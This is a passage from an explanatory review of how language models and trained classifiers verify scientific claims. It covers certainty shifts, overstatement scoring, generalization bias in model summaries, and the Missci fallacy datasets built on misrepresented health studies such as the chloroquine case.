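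They compared the model with 129 people who judged 240 such pairs. Here too, the people agreed little (an alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of about 0.25), so the researchers used the average answer as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with that average was 0.47, while a typical person's with the average of the others was 0.34. The model's correlation was also 0.16 higher than that of Wührl and colleagues' trained classifier, but the set-up favored the model because the classifier rates each text separately and tends to give both very high scores. Still, a model that matches the average reader's judgment better than most individual readers do is useful when readers disagree about a property.

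GPT-5.4-mini also found far fewer changes of certainty in human reporting. It classified 23.9% of news sentences as differing in certainty from the paper, compared with the 60% reported by Wührl and colleagues. Both figures are based on pairs from the same dataset, but the samples differ and the 60% includes tweets. Still, such a gap would be expected if labeling each sentence separately creates many apparent changes.

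### RIGOURATE

A verifier that compares a report only with the study's abstract would treat any exaggeration in the abstract as evidence. Medical researchers call such exaggeration *spin*, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts from a sample of trials with no statistically significant main result.

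James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, therefore check the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction against the rest of the paper. Their system works in four steps:

1. Eight language models read the abstract and introduction of each paper and vote on which sentences are the authors' own claims. From 872 machine learning papers, this produced 10,641 claims.
2. The models select the passages, tables and figures in the body that support each claim, again by majority vote. Only the five models that can process images judge the figures.
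3. Each model gives the claim an overstatement score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It does this once from the paper alone and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. The average of all these scores becomes the correct answer in the test.
4. The researchers train one model to find the evidence, and another to predict the score and explain it.

Training helped with both tasks. For evidence retrieval, the best model's mean average precision, which is high when the relevant passages rank near the top, rose from 45.9 to 54.2. James and colleagues evaluated overstatement scores with a measure of agreement that equals 1 if predicted and correct scores are identical and drops if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Training raised the agreement of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.32 to 0.58, ahead of the best untrained models, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B, at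 0.49. Training without the images gave 0.53, and the difference suggests that the model makes some use of the evidence and doesn't rely only on how the claim sounds.

To test how wording affects the model's score, the researchers wrote several versions of a claim about one paper on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model, and kept the evidence the same. A version that called the movement of embeddings toward the origin "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1. A version that said the authors "formally prove" convergence scored 0.85, and the model's output included the correct objection that the paper contains experiments and no proof. However, "formally prove" could also be a surface cue, meaning wording that predicts the answer without any comparison with the evidence. To find out, the researchers would need to pair the same sentence with a paper that does contain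 a proof.

### What labels made by models can establish

A model does well on this test by predicting the average score that eight other models would give. A good result shows that the eight judge overstatement consistently enough for another model to learn the pattern, but not that their judgments are correct. James and colleagues removed each annotator in turn and found that the average scores barely changed, so no single model dominated them, but all eight could still share an error. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had the best score after training, also belongs to the same family as one of the annotators, so part of its success may come from similarities between the two.

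The peer reviews are meant to bring in outside judgment, but they raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. They also increased the correlation between the models' scores. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but the models might agree more simply because they have read the same review. Reviewers also comment on a whole paper, often without mentioning the sentence in question.

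The best evidence that the scores track real overstatement comes from two PhD-level evaluators, who rated 30 claims together with their evidence. Their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at an alpha of 0.62. This is encouraging, but 30 claims are too few to show where the models go wrong, such as on mathematical claims or claims that depend on a figure. Until people have checked many more claims, the scores are better for choosing which claims to examine first than for judging which are overstated.

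### Models that overstate what they rewrite

Language models also produce the distortions a verifier has to find. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped a quantifier, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. Human coders applied these grammatical rules with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95.

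In one case, the original study concluded that two weekly doses of dulaglutide had improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so in at most 20%. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries.

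Some of these cases aren't serious because they differ from the original only in tense, as when "was associated" becomes "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee measured departure from the source, which is what matters for a summary, but didn't assess whether the studies justified the broader wording. A verifier that rejected every change of tense would reject many accurate claims.

Belem and colleagues used their GPT-5.4-mini judge to measure how often newer models change the certainty of scientific findings. When five models paraphrased findings one sentence at a time, they changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When asked to rewrite findings as news for *The New York Times*, they changed it in 44% to 75%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B did each about equally often on the scientific texts. Larger models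 weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of news rewrites and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 74.8%, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4-nano.

The changes can accumulate when a model paraphrases text repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

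Instructing models to be accurate has had mixed effects. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. In Belem and colleagues' tests, instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty reduced the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news. The instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, so the average bias was close to zero and would not reveal that certainty still changed in about 40% of the sentences.

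### Can a model that distorts detect distortion?

The two failures may well go together, because a model that treats "statins reduce the risk" and "statins reduced the risk in this trial" as equivalent may write one for the other and also miss the difference when it checks a claim. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found signs of this when they asked people and models how widely various findings applied. Compared with laypeople, models rated unquantified claims as more widely applicable, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as less widely applicable. When asked for the best wording for a statistically significant result, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people.

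A bias toward accepting causal claims would have the same effect. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) asked eight older models whether the medical literature supported 17 causal hypotheses. Each model rejected only one to three of the six unsupported hypotheses. But six is a very small sample, and the models had to find evidence themselves instead of reading a study they were given.

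GPT-5.4-mini judged certainty better than a typical person, yet by its own judgment it changed the certainty in 39.5% of its news rewrites. When writing a faithful sentence, the model has to preserve certainty while also handling style and length, whereas a judge only has to compare the certainty of two existing versions.

Yun and colleagues found a similar gap in 22 models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin, and 30 versions that researchers had rewritten to remove it. When asked directly, the models identified spin with an average accuracy of 67%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But every model, including those that were good at detecting spin, rated treatments as more likely to benefit patients when the abstracts contained it, and the difference was larger than for human experts. The models' plain-language summaries also repeated the spin.

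Suitable prompts reduced the effect of spin, which suggests that the models can use what they detect if the task requires it. Fact-checking usually tests whether a study supports a claim, without considering degree. A verifier might catch more overstatement if it also had to compare how strongly the claim and the study are worded.

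## The missing premise between a real finding and a false claim

Comparing the wording of a claim with that of its study can show that the claim goes too far, but not what assumption is needed to get from the study to the claim. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, asked language models to find that assumption. They treat a false claim as the conclusion of an argument with one true premise, taken from the study, and one or more unstated false premises. Their dataset, Missci, contains 184 such arguments, all about health claims that misrepresent a scientific publication.

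### The hydroxychloroquine claim

Vincent, Bergeron and colleagues (2005) reported in *Chloroquine is a potent inhibitor of SARS coronavirus infection and spread* that the malaria drug chloroquine strongly inhibited infection of primate cells by SARS-CoV, the virus that causes SARS. In 2020, blog posts cited the study as proof that chloroquine and its derivative hydroxychloroquine work against COVID-19. A doctor also said in a video that the study had made her start using hydroxychloroquine, according to Science Feedback's *Still no evidence that hydroxychloroquine can cure or prevent COVID-19*.

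In Missci, the claim is "hydroxychloroquine is a cure for COVID-19", and the accurate premise is that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus. This premise is true and makes the claim sound plausible. The problems appear only when the reader learns more about the study:

| What the study did | Assumption needed to reach the claim | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| It used cell cultures. | Results in cells carry over to people, because the human body consists of cells. | Composition |
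| It used the SARS virus, now called SARS-CoV-1. | The virus that causes COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, behaves the same way. | False equivalence |

A third gap is that the researchers tested chloroquine, not hydroxychloroquine. Assuming that the two drugs have the same effect is another false equivalence.

The study supports the claim only if all these assumptions hold, so closing one gap isn't enough. Science Feedback's *Blog posts inaccurately claim that a 2005 NIH study demonstrated the effectiveness* notes that by May 2020, other researchers had found that chloroquine also acts against SARS-CoV-2 in cell cultures. That finding narrowed the gap between the viruses, but not the one between cells and people. Chloroquine had already worked against Ebola and influenza in cell cultures and then failed in animals.

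In May 2020, trials of the two drugs had not yet produced a clear answer, but Science Feedback could already explain that the 2005 study didn't provide one. Evidence since then has contradicted the claim, as Science Feedback wrote in a later review.

### The argument model

In the notation of Glockner and colleagues, *S* is the publication, *c̄* is the inaccurate claim and *p₀* is the accurate premise. Each gap *i* has three parts: the content of the study that reveals it (*sᵢ*), the fallacious premise that would close it (*p̄ᵢ*) and the class of fallacy (*fᵢ*). Together, these three parts make up one line of fallacious reasoning. For a claim with *N* gaps:

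*S* ⇏ *c̄*, but {*p₀*, *p̄₁*, …, *p̄ₙ*} ⇒ *c̄*, where *n* = *N*

In words, the publication doesn't support the claim, but its true finding would support the claim if all *N* false assumptions were also true.

As in SciFact, the arrow stands for strong support, not logical proof. Glockner and colleagues include only the gaps that professional fact-checkers considered worth raising, so that small generalizations aren't all treated as fallacies.

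The model identifies what a person who knew all the relevant content of the study would have to assume to accept the claim. It does not reconstruct what the person making the claim was thinking, which may have been different. Someone who had only skimmed the chloroquine study, for example, might not know that it used cell cultures, and so would never have reasoned from cells to people.

Some unstated premises are true. One study found that the compound cucurbitacin B promotes the death of lung tumor cells. To understand why someone would cite this study for the claim "Cucumber kills lung cancer cells", a reader has to know that cucumbers contain the compound. The annotators recorded such facts separately, as "hidden premises".

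### The nine classes of fallacy

The table lists each class and its share of the 550 fallacies in Missci, based on counts from Poliakov and Shvai (2025), *MisSynth*. The last column compares the classes with the distortions from earlier sections.

| Class | Definition | Share | Related distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Ignoring evidence that counts against the conclusion | 27% | None in particular |
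| False equivalence | Treating two things as the same because they share a trait | 18% | Often scope |
| Causal oversimplification | Inferring a cause from an association, or treating one cause as the only one | 16% | Causal overstatement, in the first form |
| Ambiguity | Relying on a word or phrase that has more than one meaning | 9% | None in particular |
| Biased sample | Drawing a conclusion about a population from an unrepresentative sample | 9% | Scope |
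| Composition or division | Inferring that the whole has a property because a part has it, or the reverse | 7% | Scope |
| Hasty generalization | Drawing a conclusion about a population from a very small sample | 7% | Scope |
| False dilemma | Considering only two options when there are others, or when both could hold | 5% | None |
| Impossible expectations | Rejecting a realistic solution because it isn't perfect | 2% | None |

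Biased samples, composition or division, and hasty generalization are mismatches of scope and together account for 23% of the fallacies. For example, the claim that arthritis patients on higher doses of drug X report less pain would involve a biased sample if the trial included only older women. False equivalence often involves scope too, as when a claim applies a finding about one virus or drug to a related one. Counting all false equivalences as scope mismatches would raise the share to 41%.

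Causal oversimplification is broader than causal overstatement. It covers claims that turn a correlation into a cause and claims that exaggerate the role of a real cause. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, but it doesn't follow that ending smoking would end lung cancer.

43% of the fallacies are not distortions of scope or cause, even if every false equivalence and causal oversimplification is counted as one. Most of these are exclusions. One example is the claim that spike proteins produced by RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels, which cited researchers who had concluded that vaccination could protect against such damage. A mismatch in scope or strength can't explain how someone could get from that study to that claim, because they would have to ignore the study's conclusion.

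Other researchers have used these classes to describe how a model reaches its verdict, as in the reasoning graphs of *Beyond Verdicts* (2026).

### How the researchers built the dataset

Glockner and colleagues started with 527 articles from Health Feedback, the part of Science Feedback that reviews health claims with the help of scientists. The articles contained 8,695 links to sources the researchers considered reputable. Annotators read each link in context and found 208 that pointed to a publication the claim had misrepresented. Some were duplicates, and the annotators couldn't reconstruct an argument for a few others. That left 184 arguments with 435 gaps, about 2.4 per argument. Most of the arguments concern COVID-19.

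The annotators were three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics. At least two of them worked on each argument. They wrote the claim and the accurate premise. For each gap, they also wrote the relevant study content, the fallacious premise and its class. The most experienced annotator then merged the versions, and one of the researchers checked the result.

The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a claim had misrepresented a publication, with an alpha of 0.73 on a sample of the links. They agreed less on the class of fallacy, with an alpha of 0.52 for gaps that at least two of them had found. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' models usually detected that a citation was wrong but often failed to identify why.

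The annotators also missed gaps. When all three annotated an argument, each found on average 72.5% of the gaps in the merged version. Arguments with fewer annotators probably have more gaps that nobody recorded.

### When several fallacies fit one gap

Even careful readers can disagree about which fallacy class applies. One study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus inhibits DNA repair, and the claim was that COVID-19 vaccines do so. Someone could reach this claim by confusing the viral protein with the one involved in vaccination, which is ambiguity. They could also know the difference but assume that both proteins behave alike, which is false equivalence. Either assumption would connect the finding to the claim, and nothing in the study or the claim determines which classification is right.

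Exclusion fits even more errors, because every gap depends on some part of the study that undermines the claim, and one can nearly always describe the error as ignoring that part. Glockner and colleagues told annotators to choose a more specific class if they could, but exclusion was still the most common. It was also the fallback for errors that didn't clearly fit another class.

The dataset therefore lists more than one fallacy for some gaps, with 550 fallacies for the 435 gaps. A model's first choice counts as correct if it matches any class listed for that gap. This avoids penalizing a model for choosing ambiguity when one annotator chose it and another chose false equivalence. But a valid alternative that no annotator thought of still counts as an error.

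### What GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do

Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which are now several generations old. For each gap, a model received the claim, the accurate premise and the study content that revealed the gap. It had to write the fallacious premise and name the premise's class, ranking its answers if it gave more than one. The researchers used 30 arguments to choose prompts and the other 154, with 363 gaps, to test the models.

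The prompts described the fallacies with definitions, logical forms, examples or a combination of these. The logical form of composition, for example, is that A is part of B and has some property, so B has that property too. The researchers chose the prompts that worked best with Llama 2 and then used them with GPT-4, so other prompts might have suited GPT-4 better.

They also judged 60 answers from each set-up themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They drew half of each sample from answers whose class the automatic score had marked correct.

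| Model and prompt | First class correct, per gap | At least one gap correct, per argument | Premises that closed the gap, by human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 13% | 26% | – |
| Llama 2, definitions | 22% | 42% | 11 of 60 |
| Llama 2, logical forms | 19% | 38% | 7 of 60 |
| GPT-4, definitions | 32% | 57% | 43 of 60 |
| GPT-4, logical forms | 29% | 53% | 51 of 60 |

GPT-4 was much better at writing a missing premise than you would expect from its classification scores. With logical forms, it wrote a suitable premise in 51 of 60 cases but chose a correct class for only 29% of gaps. Sometimes the class didn't fit the premise it had written, and sometimes the class fit but the annotators hadn't listed it. Of the 60 GPT-4 answers in the sample that the automatic score had marked wrong, the researchers judged 21 to have both a suitable premise and a matching class. They estimated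 that, with definitions, GPT-4 got both right for 48% of gaps.

Automatic measures of the premises were even less useful. BERTScore, for example, compares the meaning of a generated text with that of a reference text. With logical forms, it gave GPT-4's premises 0.613 and Llama 2's 0.627, although human judges accepted 51 premises from GPT-4 and only 7 from Llama 2. Repeating the claim scored 0.611. A false premise shares most of its words with the true one and with the claim, so similarity is a poor measure of whether the premise links the study's finding to the claim.

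One rejected premise was on topic but didn't support the claim. The claim was that the world needs climate change to stop COVID-19, because the virus spreads less in warm weather. The model's premise was that fighting climate change would make the world warmer and so increase the spread of the virus, which reverses both steps of the reasoning.

The models did much better at naming the fallacy when they received the annotators' fallacious premise. GPT-4's accuracy was 74% with definitions and 77% with logical forms and examples. Llama 2's best result was 65%. This suggests that finding the missing assumption is harder than naming the fallacy. But the annotators wrote each premise to fit its fallacy class, so the premises may have contained clues that a real claim would not.

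GPT-4 did slightly better when it had to write the premise. Given definitions, it named a correct class for 32% of gaps when it also wrote the premise, compared with 27% when it only named the class. Llama 2 did slightly worse when it had to write the premise, probably because most of its premises were poor.

Later work has improved performance on the easier task of classifying the annotators' premises, which doesn't require a model to find the missing premise itself. Poliakov and Shvai had GPT-5 write 901 artificial fallacies based on studies cited in Missci and trained five small models on them. The models' macro-F1 rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4 with its best prompt.

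Some of this improvement may come from learning how the annotators worded their premises. After training, the F1 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 0.11 to 0.95 on exclusion, the annotators' fallback class, but fell from 0.61 to 0.48 on false equivalence. Such a high score on a loosely defined class suggests that the premises written for it have a recognizable form.

### The study content came from articles that explain the error

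The models in these tests did not receive the studies themselves. The annotators took the accurate premises and the study content from Health Feedback's articles, which explain to non-experts why each claim is wrong. In the chloroquine review, for instance, Science Feedback stated that nobody can infer a cure for COVID-19 from cell cultures infected with a different virus. An annotator who turns this into "the study used cell cultures" and places it beside the claim spares the model from having to find the problem in a long paper.

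Vincent and colleagues' original abstract is much less helpful. It describes the results as "suggesting both prophylactic and therapeutic advantage", which encourages the reader to think of patients. The abstract says that the infected cells came from primates, but a verifier has to infer why this matters. It also needs the information that SARS-CoV is not the virus that causes COVID-19, which an abstract from 2005 could not include. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) later linked the paraphrases to passages from the studies to make the task more realistic.

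The instructions made the task even easier. Annotators put whatever strengthened the claim into the accurate premise and whatever weakened it into the study content. The prompt stated that this content made the claim an invalid conclusion, so the model only had to explain an error, not decide whether there was one. Missci contains no accurate claims, so a model that found fallacies in everything would not be penalized. The models may also have been trained on the fact-checking articles and memorized the explanations.

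### The model assumes that the study is sound

In Missci, every error is in the reasoning from the publication to the claim. The annotators excluded cases in which a claim followed properly from a faulty publication, and they ignored objections that required other sources. This suits the question of whether a publication supports a claim, because a claim can represent a bad study accurately.

For 61 of the 184 arguments, the annotators found that the fact-checking article raised at least one concern about the publication: 39 publications had flaws or critics, 28 were preprints, two had been retracted and one was outdated, with some overlap. They found no such concern for the other 123. These labels don't always mean that a study is unreliable. Journals had accepted 16 of the 28 preprints by the time of the annotation, and some critics objected only that the researchers had left out limitations.

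The assumption matters more if someone uses the model to decide what to believe. Suppose the doctors in the drug X trial had accidentally recorded some patients' pain scores in the wrong group. A claim that repeated the published result exactly would need no fallacious premise, and a perfect verifier would label it *supported*. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the trial's data or compare its result with those of other studies.

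## Giving a checker the passages that a false claim misuses

Missci's paraphrases came from articles that explain why each claim is wrong, so a model that received them had much less to work out itself. For the successor dataset, MissciPlus, Glockner and colleagues searched the cited studies for passages matching the paraphrases. Ordinary fact-checking models normally work from such passages, so MissciPlus can test them as well as models that name fallacies.

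### From paraphrases to passages

The researchers started with the 118 Missci arguments whose studies are available in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. The studies average about 44 passages each, too many to compare by hand with every paraphrase, so a ranking model picked the closest ones, usually about six per argument. Two master's students in biology then judged whether each of these passages implied each paraphrase. If none did, one student searched the rest of the study.

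The researchers dropped four arguments with no match, leaving 114 arguments and 2,257 judged pairs. The students' agreement on whether a passage implied a paraphrase had a kappa of 0.60, or 0.45 when "probably" counted as a separate answer.

Real passages are much harder to use than paraphrases. In Missci, the limitation of the 2005 chloroquine study is that it "used cell cultures". One matching passage describes Vero E6 cells, virus adsorption and drug concentrations but doesn't contain the words "cell culture", so the reader has to know that Vero E6 is a lab-grown line of monkey kidney cells. The passage also includes the conclusion that chloroquine can effectively reduce the spread of SARS-CoV, so it contains both the true finding behind the claim and the reason the claim doesn't follow.

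The students found a passage for 88.6% of the accurate premises, but for only 72.0% of the paraphrases that reveal a gap between study and claim. Of the paraphrases without a match, 41.6% describe something the study lacks, such as an unmasked group in a study of masks. Researchers rarely list the comparisons they didn't make. Other unmatched paraphrases combine facts from several passages, or depend on a table or figure.

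A study therefore usually contains the text that supports a claim, but it may not contain the reason to doubt it. To notice a missing control group, a verifier has to know the study's whole design and work out what design the claim would need, which it can't do just by searching for the right sentence.

### Finding the passage behind the claim

The first of three tasks is to find a passage that contains the accurate premise. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct passage first, for the 75 test claims that have one:

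| Method | Among the annotated passages | In the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Order in the paper | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| INSTRUCTOR (similar meaning) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Trained fact-checkers | 0.52–0.61 | 0.31–0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | Not tested |

The fact-checkers are classifiers trained on SciFact, on one of two datasets of COVID-19 claims (CovidFact and HealthVer), or on all three. They ranked passages by the probability they assigned to the verdict *supported*. GPT-4 compared passages two at a time, which would have cost too much for whole studies.

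Even ranking the annotated passages at random does fairly well, because there are only about six and more than one can be correct. Ranking them in the order they appear in the study does better, which suggests that false claims often draw on the early parts of a study.

### Finding the passages that undermine it

In the second task, the model receives the claim and a passage the claim relies on, and ranks all the study's passages by whether they reveal a gap. The similarity methods had a mean average precision of 0.49 to 0.54, compared with 0.31 to 0.38 for the trained fact-checkers and 0.21 for random order.

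This doesn't mean that similarity methods recognize limitations. The passage a claim rests on often reveals a gap too, as in the chloroquine study. A method that looks for text similar to that passage will rank the passage itself near the top. On the validation claims, BM25 scored 0.28 when it searched with the claim alone and 0.55 when it searched with both the claim and the passage. When the researchers removed such passages from the rankings, the difference in performance between INSTRUCTOR and a trained fact-checker narrowed.

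### Stating the fallacy from real text

For the third task, the researchers gave language models the right passages and asked them for the fallacious premises and their classes. Another model, which was 79.8% accurate in cross-validation, judged whether each premise closed the same gap as one of the annotators' premises. The table shows the share of gaps that each model found, averaged over four prompts. The middle column counts only answers about gaps that a real passage also reveals.

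| Model | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, gaps with a passage | Real passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Missing passages explain only part of the decline, most of which remains when the model receives the information in scientific prose. GPT-3.5 also did worse with more text at once, finding 16.5% of the gaps when it received the passages separately but 8.9% when it received them all in one prompt.

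GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.23 on real passages when it had to give both a suitable premise and the correct fallacy class, and 0.49 when the correct class was enough. A model can therefore name the right kind of fallacy without finding the actual error.

### Trained fact-checkers accept many of the claims

All three tasks include the hint that something is wrong with the claim, which a real verifier has to find out without help. In their main experiment, Glockner and colleagues therefore gave fact-checkers the 84 false test claims without that hint.

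The trained classifiers judged each claim against each of its annotated passages, 510 in all. The researchers then combined these verdicts into one label per claim. A claim counted as *supported* if at least one passage supported it and none refuted it, as *refuted* if at least one refuted it and none supported it, and as *mixed* if it received both verdicts. It was labelled *not enough information* if every passage received that verdict.

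| Training data | Accuracy on its own test set | Supported | Mixed | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 88.9% | 55.5% | 23.3% | 4.5% | 16.7% |
| All three | 84.1% | 48.8% | 27.1% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| HealthVer | 82.1% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| CovidFact | 90.7% | 36.9% | 51.0% | 12.1% | Not an option |

The researchers counted every verdict except *supported* as a correct rejection. Even so, classifiers that were 82% to 91% accurate on their own test sets labeled 37% to 56% of the false claims as supported.

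That count is generous because it excludes mixed cases, in which the classifier judged that at least one passage supports the false claim. Adding those cases to the *supported* ones gives 66% to 88%. The CovidFact classifier has the lowest acceptance rate partly because it could choose only between *supported* and *refuted*. It judged about six passages per claim, so it often gave both verdicts.

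*Refuted* is also usually the wrong verdict. An experiment on infected cells provides too little information to settle whether hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the drug does. The three classifiers that could answer *not enough information* did so for only 12% to 17% of the claims.

The verdicts on individual passages help explain these results. The classifiers mostly answered *supported* for passages that contained the accurate premise, and this hardly changed if the passage also revealed a gap. They mostly answered *not enough information* for passages that revealed a gap but didn't contain the accurate premise, much as they did for unrelated passages.

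That second verdict is reasonable on its own, because a sentence about Vero E6 cells neither supports nor refutes a claim about curing patients. But a classifier that reads one passage at a time can't use that sentence to revise its verdict on another passage, and the rule for combining verdicts ignores *not enough information* whenever another passage received *supported*.

### Language models with and without the passages

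The language models received all the relevant passages together, so they could in principle have connected a finding with its limitation. Glockner and colleagues also asked them about the same claims without evidence, and repeated the test with 100 true claims from HealthVer and CovidFact. The table shows how often each model judged a claim true:

| Model | False claims, no passages | False claims, with passages | True claims, no passages | True claims, with passages |
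|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 24% | 30% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 44% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 39% | 47% | 78% |

Every model accepted far more false claims when it could read the studies that those claims misrepresent. The models also accepted more true claims, but GPT-4's acceptance rate for these rose only from 50% to 55%. Three of the four models became worse at separating true claims from false ones. GPT-4 accepted true claims 46 percentage points more often than false ones without the passages, but only 28 points more often with them. The gap also shrank for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and grew only for Llama 2.

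The low acceptance rates without passages don't show that the models could verify the claims. A model may have remembered the fact-checking articles. Llama 2 called all the false claims false, but also 69% of the true ones. When the researchers asked for a fact-checking article instead, again without providing evidence, no model accepted more than 2% of the false claims. But that format may push a model towards rejection, because most such articles are about false claims.

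GPT-4 called 68% of the false claims false without the passages and 34% with them. *Not enough information* rose from 28% to 39%, which is proper caution, since a verifier is supposed to set its memory aside and judge the evidence. But *true* rose more, from 4% to 27%, and no reading of the evidence justifies that answer. The models tested here are old, but *Beyond Verdicts* reported the same rise in *true* verdicts on these claims in 2026 with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B.

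### Why misused evidence is persuasive

A false claim resembles the passage it misuses because it was drawn from that passage. The chloroquine study and the claim about hydroxychloroquine both describe a drug's beneficial effect against a coronavirus, and the two drugs are related, so a model that looks for a match will find one.

The study's limitation, that it used "Vero E6 cells", shares no words with the claim that "hydroxychloroquine is a cure for COVID-19" and doesn't deny it. A reader can see why the limitation matters only after noticing that the claim moves from infected cells to patients. If the claim were that chloroquine inhibits SARS-CoV in cell cultures, the same words would help to support it. A verifier therefore can't tell from a passage alone whether it undermines a claim. It first has to work out how someone got from the study to the claim.

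A classifier is unlikely to learn this from the usual training data. SciFact includes reversed findings and pairs without suitable evidence, but neither resembles a case where a relevant, true finding is not enough to support the claim. HealthVer's claims come from web pages, whereas experts wrote SciFact's by rewriting findings. The classifier trained on HealthVer accepted 39% of the false claims, compared with 56% for the one trained on SciFact. This result is consistent with the explanation, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

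Language models might also treat the mere presence of a study as a reason to believe a claim. This would explain why they also accepted more true claims. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers didn't give the language models false claims with irrelevant passages. The explanation is less plausible for the trained classifiers, which mostly answered *not enough information* when given unrelated passages.

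Asking a model to look for fallacies doesn't reliably separate false claims from true ones. When Glockner and colleagues did so, and let the models answer that there was no fallacy, GPT-3.5 reported one in 85% of the false claims and 92% of the true ones. Llama 2 reported one in 99% of both. Llama 3 8B did slightly better, with 88% of the false claims and 78% of the true ones, but that is still too many true claims for it to be of much use as a checker.

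### What an abstract can hide

An abstract has room for the main finding but not for every limitation. It usually states that a study was observational or done in cells, but is less likely to include which patients the researchers excluded, how the doses compare with those people take, or which other causes the analysis accounted for. A claim can go beyond the study on any of these last three points and still match the abstract.

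Abstracts can also leave out unfavorable results. One of the cancer abstracts that Yun and colleagues used concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B in advanced breast cancer. A verifier given only that abstract would be missing two results: the time until treatment failed did not differ significantly, and 35.4% of patients on treatment A had died, compared with 33.5% on comparator B. The version rewritten without spin adds both.

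In this case, a careful reader could also find a problem in the original abstract. It gives a hazard ratio for disease progression of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The result is therefore compatible with a 14% higher rate of progression on treatment A, and doesn't establish that treatment A is at least as effective. But a verifier that matches the claim to the abstract's conclusion would accept it.

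Certainty can also differ between the parts of a paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion sections stated it less strongly on average than both the abstracts and the conclusions. The exceptions were the humanities and social sciences journals. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human judgments, and all the journals belong to one publisher. If the pattern holds, a claim can be as certain as a paper's abstract but more certain than its discussion.

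### DeepSciVerify

Always reading the full text has drawbacks too. It is slower, and the paper may not be freely available. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, propose reading it only when the abstract doesn't settle the question. Their system works in two stages:

1. It retrieves the cited paper's abstract, and GPT-5.4 compares it with the claim. If the verdict is *supported* or *refuted*, the system stops.
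2. If the verdict is *not enough information*, the system looks for the full text, selects the two passages most similar to the claim, and has GPT-4 give the final verdict.

The models have different roles because they make different errors. In a test with only abstracts, GPT-5.4 was cautious and mislabeled 33% of the supported claims as *not enough information*, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabeled 34% of the claims without enough evidence as *supported*. A cautious model suits the first stage because claims it labels *not enough information* get a second check, whereas claims wrongly labeled *supported* do not.

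Sadeghi and colleagues tested the system on 91 claims from SCitance, a dataset derived from SciFact. Its micro-F1, which here equals the percentage of correct verdicts, was 86.7. It settled 61 claims (67%) on the abstract and got 57 of them right. The other 30 went to the second stage, where it got 22 right. In 7 of the 8 second-stage errors, it gave a definite verdict that differed from the benchmark's label.

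GPT-4, the best model with abstracts alone, scored 82.2. The difference is about four claims, too few to be sure that the two-stage design is better. Simply adding full text when models were unsure also had small effects. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 74.4 to 79.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 81.1 to 82.4, but lowered GPT-4's to 81.3.

The result also depended on how the system selected passages. When a language model rather than the similarity search chose them, the score fell to 83.3, and the system labeled claims *supported* too often. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the model picked passages that seemed relevant but weren't strong evidence. The passages in MissciPlus had a similar effect on the models that read them.

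### Whether the benchmark contains distortions

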